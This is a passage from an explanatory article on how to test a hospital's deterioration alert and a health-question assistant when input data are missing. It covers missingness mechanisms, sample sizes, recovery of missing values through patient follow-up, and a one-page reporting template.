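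In the example, the alert scores 84% under the modelled cause and 68% in the worst case, so that is what the hospital would do. A tester who used only random deletion would have measured 74% and rejected the alert.

Recall alone isn't enough. A useful set of metrics would also include:

- **Results by group:** recall for each age group, and for patients who need an interpreter, under every mechanism.
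- **Change in ranking:** if there are several candidates, which one wins under each mechanism and how much a wrong choice would cost.
- **Calibration:** whether predicted risks match what happens, separately for patients with and without a lactate result.
- **Requests and abstentions:** how often the alert asks for a missing result or declines to give a score.

Calibration can fail even if the alert ranks patients well. An alert trained at this hospital might learn that 2.5% of patients without a lactate result deteriorate. In the worst case within the limits, the true figure is 14%, so the alert would understate their average risk more than fivefold.

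Testers should also report results for rare and unfamiliar masks separately. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) did this for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. The method used one data set to choose the width of its intervals. For masks in that data set, the intervals almost never fell short of the target probability. For new masks, they were wider and fell short slightly more often, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

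A request for a missing value is useful if the answer could change what staff do. In the masked records, the tester knows the hidden lactate value and can calculate the alert's score with it. If the alert requests lactate in 1,000 cases and the result would change the warning in only 50, staff may soon ignore the requests. The tester should also count the cases in which the alert didn't request lactate but the result would have changed the warning.

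### How many cases does a rare pattern need?

A recall measured on ten patients tells the hospital very little. For a rough 95% margin of error of d, the number of deteriorating patients needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected recall. The table assumes a recall of 80% and that 10% of all patients deteriorate.

| Margin of error | Deteriorating patients with the pattern | All patients, if 10% of deteriorating patients have the pattern | All patients, if 1% do |
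|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 6,200 | 62,000 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 24,600 | 246,000 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 68,300 | 683,000 |

The hospital's missing lactate results are an example of the 10% case. A gap in both lactate and blood pressure might be an example of the 1% case, and few hospitals see a quarter of a million emergency patients in a year. Even if the alert detects all 30 deteriorating patients with a rare pattern, it might still miss about 10% of such patients in the long run.

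Artificial masks make it much easier to test rare patterns of missing data, because the tester can impose each pattern on every complete record. A sample of 246 deteriorating patients with complete records is then enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points on each pattern, however many are tested. That margin covers only chance variation between patients, not any error from masking data in patients who wouldn't have had it missing in practice. The sample size is also still 246, even if the tester applies 100 masks to each patient.

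Rare patterns of missing data also make training harder. *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels* (2026) trained a separate model for each pattern, and some models could fail to fit because too few patients or events had the pattern. If a pattern is too rare to test, the tester should merge it with similar ones before seeing the results, or report that the model's performance on it is unknown.

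### Checking against recovered values

The best check on a modelled mechanism is to find out some of the missing values. Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data*, analyse a design in which researchers follow up a subsample of the people whose value is missing, for example by telephone. The design requires two conditions:

- Among people with missing values and the same recorded traits, those whom the researchers reach resemble those whom they don't.
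- Everyone with a missing value has some chance of being reached.

Under these conditions, researchers can test whether the original gaps were MAR, which they cannot do with the incomplete records alone. If recovered values differ from recorded ones among people with the same recorded traits, the gaps were MNAR.

HIV clinics have used such follow-up for years, because patients who stop attending may have died. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, studied 165,464 adults treated at 64 clinics in Zambia. The clinics had lost touch with 28,111 of them. Health workers looked for a random sample of 2,892 by searching records, making phone calls and travelling to people's communities. They learned whether 2,163 (75%) were alive, and about 17% had died. Including this information raised estimated mortality within two years from 1.9% to 7.0%.

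Holmes and colleagues planned their sample so that, if 10% of a clinic's patients had died, the interval for that clinic would run from about 5% to 15%. By the simple formula above, that takes about 140 patients.

A much smaller study in Botswana, *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, traced all 68 patients, out of 410, that a clinic had lost touch with. Forty of them had died, and counting them raised the reported death rate from 7.1% to 16.8%.

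Follow-up is less convincing when many people can't be found. In Botswana, the 22 patients who remained missing had started treatment with far weaker immune systems than the patients who were alive and in care. *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis*, a study from Malawi, warns that patients who can't be found may be more likely to have died than those who can. In Zambia, the share of deaths among the lost patients would be about 13% if none of the unfound patients had died and about 38% if all of them had, instead of 17%. These bounds are wide, but without any follow-up they would run from 0% to 100%.

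How researchers recover the missing values matters too. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* compared two groups of young people with HIV in southern Africa. Where staff traced lost patients in person, those patients had slightly higher mortality than patients still in care (13.4% and 12.6%). In South Africa's Western Cape, where researchers linked lost patients to other health records, their mortality was lower. The groups also differed in age and country, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but a tester still shouldn't borrow a correction from elsewhere.

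These studies all recovered missing outcomes, and none tested an AI model, but the same design would work for the alert's inputs. Each week, the hospital could choose some of the patients for whom nobody has ordered lactate, ask for their consent and measure it. The tester could then run the alert with and without each patient's result to find out how much the real gaps worsen its predictions. The tester could also use the recovered values to check the modelled cause of the gaps. If the sampled patients have an average lactate of 1.4 but the artificial masks remove values that average 2.5, the masks don't reproduce the real gaps correctly.

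Only about 10 of every 400 untested patients would deteriorate, so a simple random sample would give only a rough estimate of recall. The hospital could instead sample more of the patients the alert rates as high-risk, and weight the results to compensate. The design allows this because the choice depends only on recorded facts.

Searching existing records is less reliable. *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms* (Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 100 patients' charts that recovered 49 of 413 missing values. The review took 100 hours, including checks of values that were not missing. Reviewers looked for related diagnoses, so diabetes would stand in for a missing blood-sugar result. An algorithm recovered 73 values by searching for a longer list of diagnoses, suggested by language models and approved by clinicians.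 But both methods can recover only unhealthy values, since no diagnosis shows that a result would have been normal. A tester who treated the recovered values as a random sample would conclude that nearly all missing results are unhealthy.

For vehicles, an extra sensor can take the place of follow-up. Possenti and colleagues cite a study that used radar as a fault-free reference to diagnose problems with a camera and lidar. Researchers in that study added the faults themselves, so it shows how to detect known faults but not which ones occur on the road. A developer could record natural faults by fitting test cars with an extra sensor. It must not fail for the same reason as the sensor it checks, so a second lidar would be little use in fog.

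### A short version for a language-model assistant

The same steps work for an assistant that answers health questions, with facts in place of fields. This version is also a proposal.

| Step | For the assistant |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should a new version replace the current one? |
| Log | Clinicians read a sample of conversations, with users' consent, and note which important facts are missing |
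| Reasons | Users say whether they didn't know the fact, didn't think it mattered, or didn't want to share it |
| Diagram | Include the assistant's own questions, since they affect what users reveal |
| Metrics | Right level of urgency, whether the assistant asks for the missing fact, and how many questions it asks |
| Recovery | A nurse interviews a random sample of users and records what they left out |

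The tester writes cases with, say, 12 facts each and creates each test condition by removing three. The three could be random facts, facts that real users left out of similar conversations, or facts that a lay person wouldn't connect with the complaint, such as diabetes when someone is vomiting. To test a change in why facts are missing, the tester could remove facts that a parent might not know about a teenager. To find the worst case, the tester can try all 220 ways to remove three facts from 12 and keep the most harmful set that a user might plausibly leave out.

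A simulated user should reveal a removed fact only if the assistant asks about it. Because simulated users behave differently from people, the tester should repeat at least part of the test with human participants.

### A one-page report

Many studies report too little about missing data for readers to judge the results. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* reviewed 61 studies of patients' own accounts of their health. Of these, 39% stated no strategy for handling missing data, and only 30% considered, even informally, whether the data might be missing not at random (MNAR).

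Small technical choices can also affect the results. In one comparison of 11 imputation methods, Qian and colleagues found that SAITS had the lowest error, 0.211, when they created new artificial gaps for each batch of training data. When they created the gaps once, before training, its error rose to 0.267 and it ranked third.

*Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies* (Lee, Tilling and colleagues, 2021) proposes a general framework called TARMOS. *Regression without regrets* lists it alongside STROBE and TRIPOD, two older guidelines for reporting studies. Below is a shorter template for robustness tests, filled in for the hospital alert.

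| Item | Entry for the alert |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to switch on the alert |
| System and version | Name, date, and how it handles a missing lactate result |
| Test cases | 10,000 complete records, 1,000 deteriorating; where they came from and how they differ from the hospital's patients |
| Gaps in use | Lactate missing for 40% of patients when the alert runs; main reasons and dates of the log |
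| Assumed causes | The diagram, who checked it, and which causes nobody records |
| Masks | The five conditions, rate for each input, random seeds, code, and when in the process the gaps were made |
| Limits for the worst case | Odds of a missing result at most twice as high for deteriorating patients; who chose this limit and why |
| Pass marks | Recall of 80% under present practice and 70% within the limits; date of the decision |
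| Results | Recall, calibration and requests for each condition and group, with margins of error and numbers of patients |
| Check on real gaps | How many missing values staff tried to recover, how many they recovered, and what they found |
| Not tested | Patterns that were too rare, silent gaps, and changes outside the limits |
| Next review | When the hospital changes its testing rules, or after six months |

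### Practical objections

Changing only the test data adds little computing time. Khan and colleagues found that running one trained model on several test sets took about as long as running it on one. Retraining can take much longer, since their slowest imputation method needed an average of 29 hours on the largest data set. Staff time will often cost more than the computing in either case. A hospital with a small budget could start with random deletion, one modelled cause and one changed mechanism, and recover missing values only if a plausible mechanism would reverse its decision.

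Hospitals may be unable to share patients' records, and even a mask can be sensitive because it shows which tests a person had. In that case, the developer can send the test to the hospital and receive only the results. A hospital could also publish a formula for its gaps, such as one that gives the chance of a missing lactate result based on a patient's age and pulse. Testers could also use artificial data. *Incorporating Missingness in a Framework for Generating Realistic Synthetic Randomized Controlled Trial* (2025) generates artificial patients with gaps in their data and compares them with real patients, one variable at a time. Even if each variable matches, the gaps may be in the wrong patients' data, so the tester would need to check that separately.

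Some researchers simulate missing data because, as Hong and colleagues write, nobody can precisely identify the mechanisms behind gaps in health records. That uncertainty is a good reason to test several mechanisms, but not to default to random deletion, which also assumes a mechanism. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case test can create false confidence if its limits leave out an important real change. The template therefore includes questions about who set the limits and what the test didn't cover.

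Developers might tune their models to the chosen masks. This does no harm if the masks match real use, since the hospital wants a model that handles its actual gaps, but the model may fail on any other kind of gap. To reduce this risk, the tester can publish most of the causes of missing data but keep the exact masks secret, hold back one cause entirely, and replace the masks as new logs come in. If a model does well on the published causes and badly on the hidden one, the developer has probably tuned it too closely to the published ones.

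Tests built for one hospital are also hard to compare with tests built for another, which may be one reason random deletion is popular. *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics*, a review of research on gaps in health records, found that 29 of 46 studies dealt with data missing completely at random (MCAR), partly because accuracy is then easy to determine. Keeping random deletion as one of the five conditions, with a standard rate and published seeds, preserves a baseline for comparing models on the same artificial task. The hospital can use the other four conditions for its own decision.
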